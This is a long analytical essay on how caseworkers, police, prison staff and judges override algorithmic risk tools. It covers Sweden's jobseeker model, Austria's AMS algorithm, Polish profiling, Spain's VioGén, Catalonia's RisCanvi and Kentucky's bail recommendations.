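Rambjer studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. Jobseekers chose a meeting time and the agency assigned whichever caseworker had that slot, so they were matched by chance. Rambjer checked this by comparing the jobseekers of different caseworkers and found no meaningful differences. Caseworkers didn't coach jobseekers or monitor their job search, so if one caseworker's jobseekers did better than another's, the likely cause was the caseworker's decisions.

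Caseworkers departed from the model's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. They overrode 54% of recommendations to give help (about 6,500 people) but only 9% of recommendations to let the person search alone (roughly 11,000 people). The second group is larger because the model recommended searching alone for about nine in ten people. Overall, caseworkers left 87% of people to search alone, compared with the 91% recommended by the model.

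These figures include some overrides that weren't disagreements. The agency's data do not record the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer mostly had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone who was due to start a course but found a job first would count as an override.

Rambjer first tests whether caseworkers gave help to the people who needed it most. If they did, the people they left to search alone should have found work at a high rate. But that rate also depends on how many people a caseworker leaves alone, because one who leaves only the most employable half alone will get a better result than one who leaves nearly everyone alone. Rambjer therefore compares each caseworker with the model at the same share. If a caseworker left 87 of every 100 people to search alone, Rambjer compares them with the 87 whom the model ranked as most employable.

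Some of those 87 got help, though, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. This is the selective labels problem, and Rambjer gets round it with a method that other economists developed for bail decisions:

1. Take only the jobseekers whom the model ranked in the top 87%. Thanks to the booking system, each caseworker met a roughly random sample of them.
2. For each caseworker, calculate what share of this group she left to search alone and how many of those people found work.
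3. Plot the second number against the first for all the caseworkers, and draw a straight line through the points.
4. Extend the line to the point where a caseworker would have left the whole group alone. The employment rate at that point is an estimate of what strict adherence would have produced.

The method makes no assumption about whether the programmes work. It assumes that the line stays straight beyond the range covered by actual caseworkers, but this extension is short because some caseworkers left as many as 97% of their jobseekers out of the programmes. Rambjer also tried a method without the straight-line assumption, which takes the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone whose result is unknown, but the resulting range was too wide to be of much use.

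Among people left to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the model. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the model on this measure.

Both the caseworkers and the model did only slightly better than random selection at choosing who should search for work alone. If the agency had chosen people at random, about 55.6% of them would have found full-time work within six months. The share was 1.8 percentage points higher with the model's choices and 0.5 points higher with the caseworkers'.

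The agency's managers also made the results worse by using cutoffs that rose with how long a person had been unemployed, which moved help towards people who had already been out of work for a long time. Without those cutoffs, the model's ranking would have done 2.8 points better than the lottery, so the managers' adjustment worsened the results almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides did. The managers may have thought this worthwhile, because the government had told the agency to give priority to the long-term unemployed as well as to people at risk of becoming long-term unemployed.

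### A weak model

The agency put the model's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. It could use only inputs held in one database and could not verify what jobseekers said about themselves. With so little information about individuals, the model relied heavily on postcode-level data such as local income and unemployment, which don't distinguish between neighbours.

The outcome data the model learned from was also unreliable. When staff checked case files by hand, 20 to 25% contained a note, missing from the agency's registers, that the person had found work or started studying. The model had therefore learned to treat some people who had found jobs as still looking for work.

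A caseworker who knew all this would have had good reason to be sceptical of the model. Yet four out of five caseworkers did worse than the model at identifying jobseekers who could manage alone, perhaps because someone can know that a model is weak without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong.

### Why the caseworkers did worse

Rambjer thinks the obvious explanation, that caseworkers were bad at predicting who would find a job, is incomplete. Caseworkers left 502 people to search alone because, according to the recorded reason, they were likely to find work. These people found work 6.8 percentage points more often than the lottery benchmark, so the caseworkers apparently had some ability to predict who would find work.

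This argument is weaker than it looks, because a caseworker who predicts better than chance but worse than the model would also lower the employment rate. Rambjer also reports a smaller breakdown of 69 such cases. The employment rate was 35% where the caseworker had done worse than the model overall and 56% where the caseworker had done better. Neither figure is clearly above the benchmark.

The other recorded reasons are better evidence, because they show that many overrides weren't predictions at all:

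| Reason for leaving someone to search alone | People | Employment rate compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or starts a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find a job | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Gets help from a "transition organisation" run by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
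| Declined the help | 195 | 32 points lower |

The first row contains the broken-leg cases. A person who starts a job next month doesn't need a coach, but the model has no data about the job.

The third and fourth rows reflect the agency's own eligibility criteria, which exclude people who sit on company boards or get help from elsewhere, however poor their prospects. A caseworker who follows these criteria does worse on Rambjer's measure without having made a bad prediction. The last row is more debatable, because caseworkers are supposed to consider what jobseekers want but can still insist on a course, and people who then refuse risk a cut in their benefits. Whether a caseworker was wrong to give way depends on how much a reluctant person gets out of a course.

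These reasons can explain only part of the shortfall. As a group, people whom caseworkers chose not to help, against the model's recommendation, found work at about the benchmark rate. Much of the shortfall therefore probably comes from the other 11,000 or so overrides, in which caseworkers helped people who might well have found jobs anyway. These were the most common overrides, but nobody can check why caseworkers made them, because the agency required reasons only for overrides it wanted to discourage.

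### Need and benefit

Caseworkers may have been trying to help the people who would gain most, rather than those with the worst prospects. The agency expected them to consider both. Rambjer writes the value of giving help to a person as

α(1 − *y*₀) + (1 − α)γ,

where *y*₀ is the chance of finding work without help, γ is how much help would raise that chance, and α is the weight that policymakers put on need as opposed to benefit.

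Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work alone and a 22% chance with help, while another has a 40% chance alone and a 55% chance with help. If need and benefit count equally (α = 0.5), helping the first is worth 0.41 and helping the second 0.375, so the first should get priority. If need counts for only a fifth (α = 0.2), the values are 0.176 and 0.24, so the second should. The Swedish model would always choose the first, because it predicts only *y*₀, the chance of finding work without help. That choice is right for every value of α only if people with better prospects always gain less from help. A caseworker who could recognise that the second jobseeker would gain more from help might therefore make better choices than a model that forecast unemployment perfectly.

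To test whether overrides helped jobseekers find work, Rambjer compares caseworkers who often overrode the model with those who rarely did, again relying on the chance allocation of jobseekers to caseworkers. Going from no overrides to the average rate of 13.5% lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months, the estimated effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

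Part of the early loss could arise because people on a course have less time to look for work. But the results were similar, though slightly weaker, when Rambjer left out everyone still in a programme. Most of the loss came from whom caseworkers chose to help rather than how many. Vocational training may still benefit participants after two or three years, which a 12-month follow-up would miss. On the evidence so far, caseworkers provided somewhat less help to the neediest without increasing employment.

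The 20% of caseworkers who beat the model had about the same pay and experience as their colleagues, but they overrode it less often and left more people to search alone. Their jobseekers were also more likely to be in work, which is to be expected because Rambjer identified these caseworkers by the employment rate among people left to search alone, who make up most of every caseload. The finding doesn't show that they knew how to choose programmes. The people they did send for help were less likely than those their colleagues sent to have found full-time work a year later (25% against 33%), though that may be because they sent people with poorer prospects.

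### Immigrants and natives

The model recommended help for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Caseworkers gave help to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden. This closed most of the gap, mainly because caseworkers helped more Swedish-born people than the model recommended.

Immigrants in the data have poorer prospects of finding work, so some gap between immigrants and natives in the model's recommendations is to be expected. Rambjer adjusts for each group's estimated prospects and still finds a gap of about seven points, which the paper describes as bias against natives. The adjustment assumes that in a fair system, the share of a group that gets help rises in proportion as the group's average prospects fall. That standard is debatable when only about one person in ten gets help, because a group whose scores are only slightly lower on average can have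 far more than its share of people at the very bottom. Even a well-calibrated model could therefore produce a large gap.

The caseworkers' correction seems to have lowered employment within six months among natives by about 1.6 percentage points at the average rate of overrides. Rambjer concludes that it did not affect immigrants' employment, but the estimate for them, a fall of about 0.9 points, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the effect on natives.

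The model recommended help slightly more often for women than for men, but caseworkers gave it more often to men. They also slightly widened the model's gap in favour of older jobseekers.

### A better model and a looser rule

In April 2023 the agency replaced the model with one that takes into account how long a person has been unemployed. The agency puts the new model's accuracy at 74.9%. Caseworkers now see a ranked list of the facts that most affected the prediction. The agency also abolished the committee, and caseworkers can override any recommendation in any direction without approval.

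Rambjer's data end before this change, so they don't show its effects. The 2022 results give little reason to expect that more freedom alone would help, especially now that the model is harder to outperform. The list of facts might help if it lets caseworkers see whether the model has already taken into account what they know.

Caseworkers who are free to override a tool can also ignore it, as they largely did in the employment pilot mentioned earlier. The economists Behncke, Frölich and Lechner ran that pilot in Switzerland as a randomized trial. Its software addressed whether jobseekers would benefit from support, which the Swedish model does not. Rambjer reports that the trial found no significant difference in employment, but too few caseworkers followed the advice to show whether it was any good.

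### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a model in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for caseworkers from January 2021. The model estimated a person's chance of working a set number of days within a set period, based on factors such as age, sex, nationality group, education, health problems, care duties and previous employment. It then assigned the person to a high, medium or low prospects group.

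VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* explains that the middle group was to get the most help. People with high prospects would get quick help with finding a vacancy. Those with low prospects would still have access to 90 to 95% of the service's programmes but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Sweden gave priority to need, while Austria assumed that people in the middle had the most to gain. That assumption is plausible, and reminders to the New York students did help those in the middle most, but Austria's model predicted only employment, not the effect of a course.

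A Swede whom the model wrongly rated as hard to employ therefore got extra help, while an Austrian could lose the chance of an expensive course. Kontrast.at, a news site linked to the Social Democrats, reported that the Austrian model subtracted 0.14 points for being a woman and another 0.15 for care duties, which it counted against mothers but not fathers. It subtracted 0.7 points for being over 50. These weights may well have reflected real disadvantages in the Austrian labour market, but an agency can add to those disadvantages if it responds by offering less help.

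According to the German weekly Jungle World, the AMS said the model had a hit rate of 85%, the highest of any such tool in the EU. This figure can't be compared directly with Sweden's 68%, because a hit rate depends on how common the outcome is.

### Instructions meant to keep caseworkers in charge

The AMS had thought harder than most agencies about how to stop caseworkers from simply accepting the result. In its guidelines, it told them to use the calculated prospects as a starting point for a conversation with the jobseeker, and then to decide for themselves. If the jobseeker disagreed with the caseworker's assessment, the caseworker had to record this in the jobseeker's support agreement.

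Training covered what the model left out, including motivation, debts, housing problems and details of a person's qualifications beyond the three levels of education it recorded. A caseworker could see an explanation of why the model had put someone in a group, and could ask a designated colleague in her office to check a result that looked odd. Once she had corrected a result, the software could not change it back.

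The AMS also planned to have managers track how often caseworkers corrected the model, so that they could step in if someone always accepted its answer. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff felt that managers were counting overrides in order to reduce them.

### Five years in court

On 16 August 2020, before the system became compulsory, Austria's data protection authority banned it, effective January 2021. The authority acknowledged that the guidelines left the final decision to caseworkers. But it objected that nobody outside the employment service could enforce these internal instructions, and that caseworkers with less time for each meeting might routinely adopt the model's result.

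The AMS appealed, and the courts ruled three times on whether the caseworkers' role was enough:

- *December 2020.* The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. The guidelines clearly gave the final decision to caseworkers, so in its view the model wasn't deciding anything. Whether caseworkers would actually follow the guidelines was a separate question, which it declined to consider.
- *December 2023.* The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned that ruling. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily enough.
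- *September 2025.* The Federal Administrative Court looked at the case again and sided with the AMS, this time after examining how caseworkers were supposed to use the model.

The 2023 ruling is the most useful of the three for designing training. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that instructions and courses might keep caseworkers from relying *exclusively* on the model. But the model's result could still largely determine a person's group, even if caseworkers had a formal right to decide otherwise. The lower court had not established how much weight other information would carry, so the judges sent the case back.

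In 2025 the lower court found that the caseworkers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature", in PPC Land's translation. It relied on the training, the compulsory conversation, the power to correct results and the monitoring of corrections. It saw no sign that caseworkers would nonetheless let the model decide.

The court based this prediction about how people behave largely on the AMS's instructions to caseworkers. The safeguards are sensible, and corrections are monitored better than at most agencies. But the compulsory system never started, so there are no figures on how often caseworkers across the country would have disagreed with it. Douglas County's caseworkers also had training and complete freedom to decide, and some still misunderstood what the score was based on.

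The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The ruling came too late to save the project, because the ban had also covered storing the data and the AMS had deleted it all in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive the model and that today one would probably use AI instead, VOL.AT reports.

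### Poland, where almost nobody changed the result

Poland's experience is a reason to doubt that a right to override the model has much effect by itself. From 2014, caseworkers in local employment offices asked each unemployed person 24 questions and entered the answers into software that calculated a score and assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could legally receive. People in the third profile, classed as furthest from the labour market, could receive very little.

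Caseworkers could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw that studied the system. The reasons given were that caseworkers had too little time to think about individual cases, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective.

None of these reasons has anything to do with the profile being right, although a low override rate can also mean that a model is good. The rate may also understate how often caseworkers disagreed, because a caseworker who wanted a different profile could have influenced the result through the way she asked the questions or recorded the answers, without registering an override.

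The Swedish override rate of 13.5% is more than 20 times the Polish rate. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap solely to the rule on who has the final say, and some of the Swedish overrides weren't real disagreements. Still, Swedish caseworkers could make most overrides without explaining them, while Polish caseworkers worried about what a supervisor would think.

Poland's profiling system ended in 2019 after a legal challenge unrelated to how caseworkers used it. The country's human rights ombudsman took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the tribunal ruled that the government had specified which personal data the system could use in a ministerial regulation, although the constitution required an act of parliament. The government could have passed such an act, but it chose to abolish profiling instead.

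## Risk levels used by Spanish police and Catalan prisons

Spanish police use a computer system called VioGén to help decide how closely to protect a woman from a violent partner. Like Poland's employment caseworkers, they rarely change the computer's result. The interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, and by January 2025 they had made over 7.1 million assessments with it. Catalan prisons use a different tool, RisCanvi, to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend.

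### From 35 indicators to a risk level

When a woman reports a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators. They cover the violence so far, the man's jealousy, debts, addictions and criminal record, the woman's situation, any children, and whether she thinks he could kill her. The ministry's manual, *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), teaches officers to let her tell her story freely instead of reading her the form, and to check her account with witnesses and relatives and against medical reports. If they can't decide between two grades of severity, they should choose the more severe one.

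The software gives each indicator a weight and adds up the weights. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the cutoffs for an earlier version of the form. A score of up to 9.4 out of a possible 77 meant "no risk appreciated", and more than 45.3 meant extreme risk, with low, medium and high in between. The developers chose the cutoffs partly to match the number of women the police could protect, so a level reflects police resources as well as danger. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels and about one in 5,000 was at the highest.

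Since March 2019, a second calculation has estimated the risk of homicide and can raise a case's risk level automatically. Its developers reported that it picked out 84% of homicide cases, but also 40% of other cases. According to the ministry, about 3 in 10,000 women in the system have been killed. At that rate, the calculation would pick out about 4,000 of every 10,000 women, including two or three who would be killed.

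The New York Times reported in 2024 that women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls. At higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, and at the extreme level they guard her around the clock. Officers must provide the measures set for each level and may add others.

The manual opens by describing an assessment as a probabilistic estimate to help officers decide, not a prediction of the future. But a label such as "low" doesn't convey a probability, and an officer could take it to mean "safe". According to the ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated low later reported being harmed again.

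### Officers can raise a level but not lower it

The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a protocol from the ministry's security department. They differ less from the previous rules than the publicity around the 2025 overhaul suggested:

| | March 2019 to June 2025 | From 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | No risk appreciated, low, medium, high, extreme | Low, medium, high, extreme |
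| Change an officer may make | Raise the level | Raise the level |
| Justification | Information that makes a higher level advisable | Signs not covered by the form that make a higher level necessary to protect the woman |

This is a one-way override, like the one in California's child welfare tools. The newer wording is stricter because it limits overrides to private information, meaning facts the model doesn't use. That should keep officers from counting the same fact twice, such as a weapon already recorded on the form. It also means an officer who thinks the software gives weapons too little weight has no clear grounds for overriding it.

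The Spanish protocols deal separately with facts that make a woman safer. If the man goes to prison, police can suspend the case without lowering the risk level, on the reasoning that the level describes how dangerous he would be if he could reach her. Prison is like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and officers can act on it without disputing the score.

The ministry abolished the "no risk appreciated" label because some women given it later suffered serious attacks. Police must also enter more information than before, officials said in The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), a legal critique of VioGén, describes the overhaul as expanding human oversight. The overhaul may expand oversight by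 giving officers better information, but it did not give them more power to override the model.

### Accepting the level 95% of the time

Officials told The New York Times that police accept the computed level in about 95% of cases. Eticas' audit and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) give the same figure, but both took it from a study published in 2014, and Sanz Gallardo took it from Eticas. All four sources may therefore rely on a single count, made before the ministry rewrote the protocol in 2016, 2019 and 2025.

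Even a new count of 95% could not establish automation bias, because officers could have that acceptance rate whether they chose which scores to change well or at random. Suppose the software rates 10,000 women as low risk and, in line with the ministry's figure, 1,400 of them will suffer further violence. Officers accept the level for 9,500 women and raise it for 500, so the acceptance rate is 95%. About 70 of those 500 would be among the 1,400 if officers chose them at random, but all 500 might be if officers had excellent information.

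The rules also hide disagreement. An officer who thinks a level is too high must accept it, and one who wants a higher level can get it by adjusting the answers, as a Polish caseworker could.

The ministry could learn more by comparing women who had the same computed level, but whose level officers either raised or left alone. If the women whose level was raised suffered more violence, the officers had probably spotted real danger. If they didn't, the extra protection might have worked, which is the selective labels problem again. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher interviewed by The New York Times, suggests having people state their decision before they see the computer's. This would at least make it possible to count real disagreements, and it was one of the procedures that reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

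Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the automatic level more when the pandemic increased their workload, which is some indirect evidence of automation bias. A heavier workload doesn't make a model more accurate, so unless the cases had changed, some of the extra agreement was probably unthinking.

### The killing of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband broke a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer filled in the form for VioGén, which rated her at low risk, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband spent the night in custody and was free the next day. Seven weeks later, when she was 32, he stabbed her to death and then killed himself.

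The officer who accepted the low rating had also supplied the answers it was based on. The manual asks officers to check a woman's account with other sources, but neighbours who had heard Hemid scream told The New York Times that the police did not interview them. The police also didn't speak to staff at her children's school, who had noticed signs of trouble. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. The form may well have been incomplete, and if so, the low rating was partly a result of how the police investigated.

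The software used those answers to rate her risk "low". The police have not released the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers or the weights were wrong. Possibly neither was, since one killing can't show that a rating was wrong. The ministry has the records to check whether women with answers like hers suffer more violence than a "low" rating implies.

The protocol gave little protection to people rated low risk. According to Eticas, it also called for routine reassessment of such cases every 60 days, and Hemid died about 50 days into that interval. She had won a restraining order within days of the attack, but family and friends said that her husband moved to within 500 metres of her and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law said he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because she had a low risk score. The rating, which was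 meant to guide the police, seems to have discouraged other people from calling them.

On this evidence, the officer's failure to override the software is the hardest part to judge, because nobody outside the police knows what reason there was to doubt it. The thin investigation and the weak follow-up are better documented. The 2025 protocol addresses the follow-up. If a court grants an order to a woman at low risk, the police must now reassess her within 15 days of the first assessment, and if the man breaches the order, they must fill in the full form again.

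In a similar case in 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman at negligible risk after her husband punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later he killed her. In 2020, in a case brought by her family, a Spanish court held the state responsible for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her.

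### An audit without the data

Eticas first approached the ministry about VioGén in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It offered a free and confidential audit, which the ministry never accepted. Eticas then studied the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence. They interviewed 31 women, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public court data on homicides.

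About 80% of the women reported problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk level. One believed that the score set the distance in a restraining order. The sample is too small and selective to generalize from these percentages, but many of the women had been in shock when they answered, which could plausibly make the software's ratings wrong. The New York Times describes a woman who was repeatedly rated low because fear and shame had stopped her telling the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme.

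The homicide analysis is much weaker. Eticas looked at 126 women who had reported a man before he killed them. Because 71 of them had no protection order, it counted those as cases VioGén missed. But judges grant those orders, and the data did not include VioGén's risk levels. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect the whole system, but still concludes that women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". It bases this on protection orders, which 6 of 21 women without children had received, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. It is a reason to ask the ministry for the actual risk levels, but it is not evidence that they are biased.

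Eticas makes a stronger case when it asks for access, pointing out that most studies of VioGén are by people who helped build it or have ties to the ministry or the police.

The ministry does not appear to have published a reply to the audit, but it answered similar criticism from The New York Times in 2024. The newspaper had found risk levels for 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 counts all the women killed after an assessment, and the ministry would not disclose their risk levels.) The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

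The two lowest levels accounted for 56% of these deaths but 83% of active cases. Women at the higher levels were therefore nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they had more protection. The comparison is rough because the deaths go back to 2010 and the 83% is from 2024, but it suggests that the levels separate women by risk. The lowest levels can still account for most of the deaths because they include so many more women.

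The ministry also called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had reduced violence. Government figures show that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, but there was no comparison group. Women may also have become more willing to report less serious violence over those years, which would lower the rate even if the software had no effect.

### Who can overrule RisCanvi

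Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about an inmate, such as age at first offence and level of education, to estimate the chance that the inmate will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. It sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk. Psychologists, social workers and lawyers on the prison staff use the risk level in their own evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole.

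Prison staff may overrule the level and, unlike Spanish police, may lower it if they give a justification. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) does not report how often staff do so. The original score remains available after an override, and the paper mentions press reports of cases in which staff had lowered a high score and prosecutors then cited the original to oppose the inmate's release. Allegheny County avoids this problem by never showing its score to the courts.

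There are good reasons to doubt RisCanvi's predictions. Singh and Castillo tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. It failed to flag 84% of those who returned. Its predictions were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 71% for predicting that nobody would return. These figures imply that about 27% of the people it did not flag returned to prison, hardly fewer than the 29% in the whole group.

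*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how people predict reoffending with a tool's support. Singh and Castillo, who is an author of both papers, summarise it as showing that assessments are most accurate when they follow a structured approach and trained professionals can overrule the model. This is more favourable to overrides than the Swedish results, in which most caseworkers did worse than the model. A professional who has worked through the same list of facts for every inmate may have a better idea of what the model has left out.

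The user study also found that experts and lay people tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. This might be a reason to require more justification for raising a level than for lowering it, the reverse of the Spanish police rule. But RisCanvi underestimates risk so heavily that many increases could be correct.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Replacing RisCanvi with a better model would still involve arbitrary choices. Singh and Castillo built replacements using records of about 17,500 releases. Each added up points for the same 43 facts and predicted a return to prison if the total passed a cutoff. They started the computer's search from ten different places and found 78 versions that were almost equally accurate on past cases and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. The versions weighted the same facts quite differently, and nothing in the data made any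 one of them the right choice.

If *r* of *K* models predict that a person will return to prison, the share of pairs of models that disagree about that person is

*r*(*K* − *r*) / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2].

The share of model pairs that disagree about a person ranges from zero, when all 78 models make the same prediction, to just over half, when they split 39 to 39. Averaged over the people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time. In theory, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate here, could agree as little as 54% of the time if they made their mistakes on different people.

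All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. Most of the other 30% had totals close to the cutoff. For someone in this remaining group, two randomly chosen models gave opposite answers about three times in ten. Whether the prison called that person high risk could depend on which of the 78 models it installed.

When a psychologist disagrees with the score of someone in this group, another model that is just as good might give the same rating as she does. Her override goes against a modelling choice, and on average it should reduce accuracy only slightly. But if all 78 models rate an inmate as high risk, then to justify an override she needs a fact outside the information they all use. Staff can't tell these cases apart unless the software shows how close a case is to the cutoff or how many models give the same rating, and nobody has tested whether showing them this would improve overrides.

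Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score from any of the 78 models, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a typical single model, this lowered the false alarm rate from 43% to 28% among people who did not return to prison, but raised the miss rate from 17% to 31% among those who did. For the 2019 releases, that is about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more misses. The policy is worth adopting if a miss is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, but how bad each error is can't be determined from the data.

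They recommend it only for punitive decisions, where a score that is too high harms the person it describes. When a woman reports a violent partner, a score that is too low can leave her without enough protection, so the same reasoning would give her the highest risk level that any equally accurate model produced. The Spanish police would then need enough officers to protect her at that level.

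## American bail hearings, where judges may depart from a recommended release

Judges in Kentucky must give a reason to require money bail from a defendant whose risk level is low or moderate, much as Spanish police must give a reason to raise a woman's risk level. American courts have decades of experience with rules like this, which leave the decision to a person but make it harder to depart from a formula. Sentencing guidelines are the older example. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the guideline sentence. The mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed, even though the guidelines were only advisory.

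Courts are also easier to study than most agencies because many assign cases to judges more or less at random and record missed court dates and new arrests.

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require money bail, or keep her in jail. Defendants who can't pay bail also stay in jail. In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, according to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025).

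### From a checklist to a recommendation

In 2011 Kentucky scored defendants with 12 yes-or-no questions. A man with a steady job and a local address who faced a minor charge would get 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 points each for a missed court date, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. His total of 13 would be the highest score that counted as moderate risk. An old felony conviction would add one point and make him high risk.

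A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the defendant and the charges, and often gave the risk level, but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

The risk level came with no recommendation until House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011. Under the law, the recommended decision for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, and there was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could still require money bail but had to give a reason, and a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law also required the call to include the risk level.

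The legislature was asking judges to release many more defendants without money bail. Judges had been releasing fewer than a third this way, and a recommendation that matched their practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature chose scores below 14, which covered the low- and moderate-risk cases, about 90% of the total. It left the scoring unchanged but raised the level of risk it wanted judges to accept.

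Other places use a decision grid. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, each defendant gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The grid gives a recommendation for each pair of scores. It recommends release without conditions for two low scores and release with check-ins for middling ones. For a defendant with a 5 for missing court and a 4 for a new arrest, it recommends reporting in person. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for a new arrest, whatever the other score is.

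### Kentucky after the law

The Intercept (2020) reported on a study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who tracked releases in Kentucky over several years. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

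The law had less effect on how many people left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by 4. Release without money bail rose more, probably in part because some defendants who no longer had to pay would otherwise have paid and gone home.

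A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this was due to the recommendation. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so judges saw a different mix of defendants. In July 2013 Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor tool that more than 40 counties have used, and the switch may have caused some of the fading.

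### What a recommendation adds to a score

Albright's study avoids both problems by leaving out the offences for which police now had to issue citations and using only data from before the switch to the new tool. It also has a comparison group, because high-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law. The data cover more than 130,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013.

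Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The recommendation changed many decisions, but judges still overrode it for about half the people it covered.

Some of that increase might have come from the risk level, which judges now had to hear. To separate its effect from that of the recommendation, Albright compares defendants just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk with those just above it. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. That gap partly reflects the labels "moderate" and "high", and partly felony convictions, which are more common just above the cutoff. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves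 6.2 points for the recommendation, compared with a base of 16%.

Even 6.2 points may be slightly too high, since some judges hadn't heard the risk level before the law. Albright estimates how many by comparing cases on either side of the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same but the label changes. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. With that correction, the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%. The 80% figure is rough because the data cover only about 12 weeks before the law.

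A simpler check, on defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, is more persuasive. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so judges can't have learned anything about their risk from the recommendation. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too, from 66%.

### Protection from blame

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. People notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have committed one. A judge worried about criticism will therefore lean towards requiring money bail.

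In Albright's model, *p* is the chance of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) if the judge doesn't demand money, and *M* is the blame the judge would get for it. If the judge does demand money, *d* is the chance that the defendant stays in jail, and *D* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge demands money when *p* × *M* is larger than *d* × *D*, or

*p* > *dD* / *M*.

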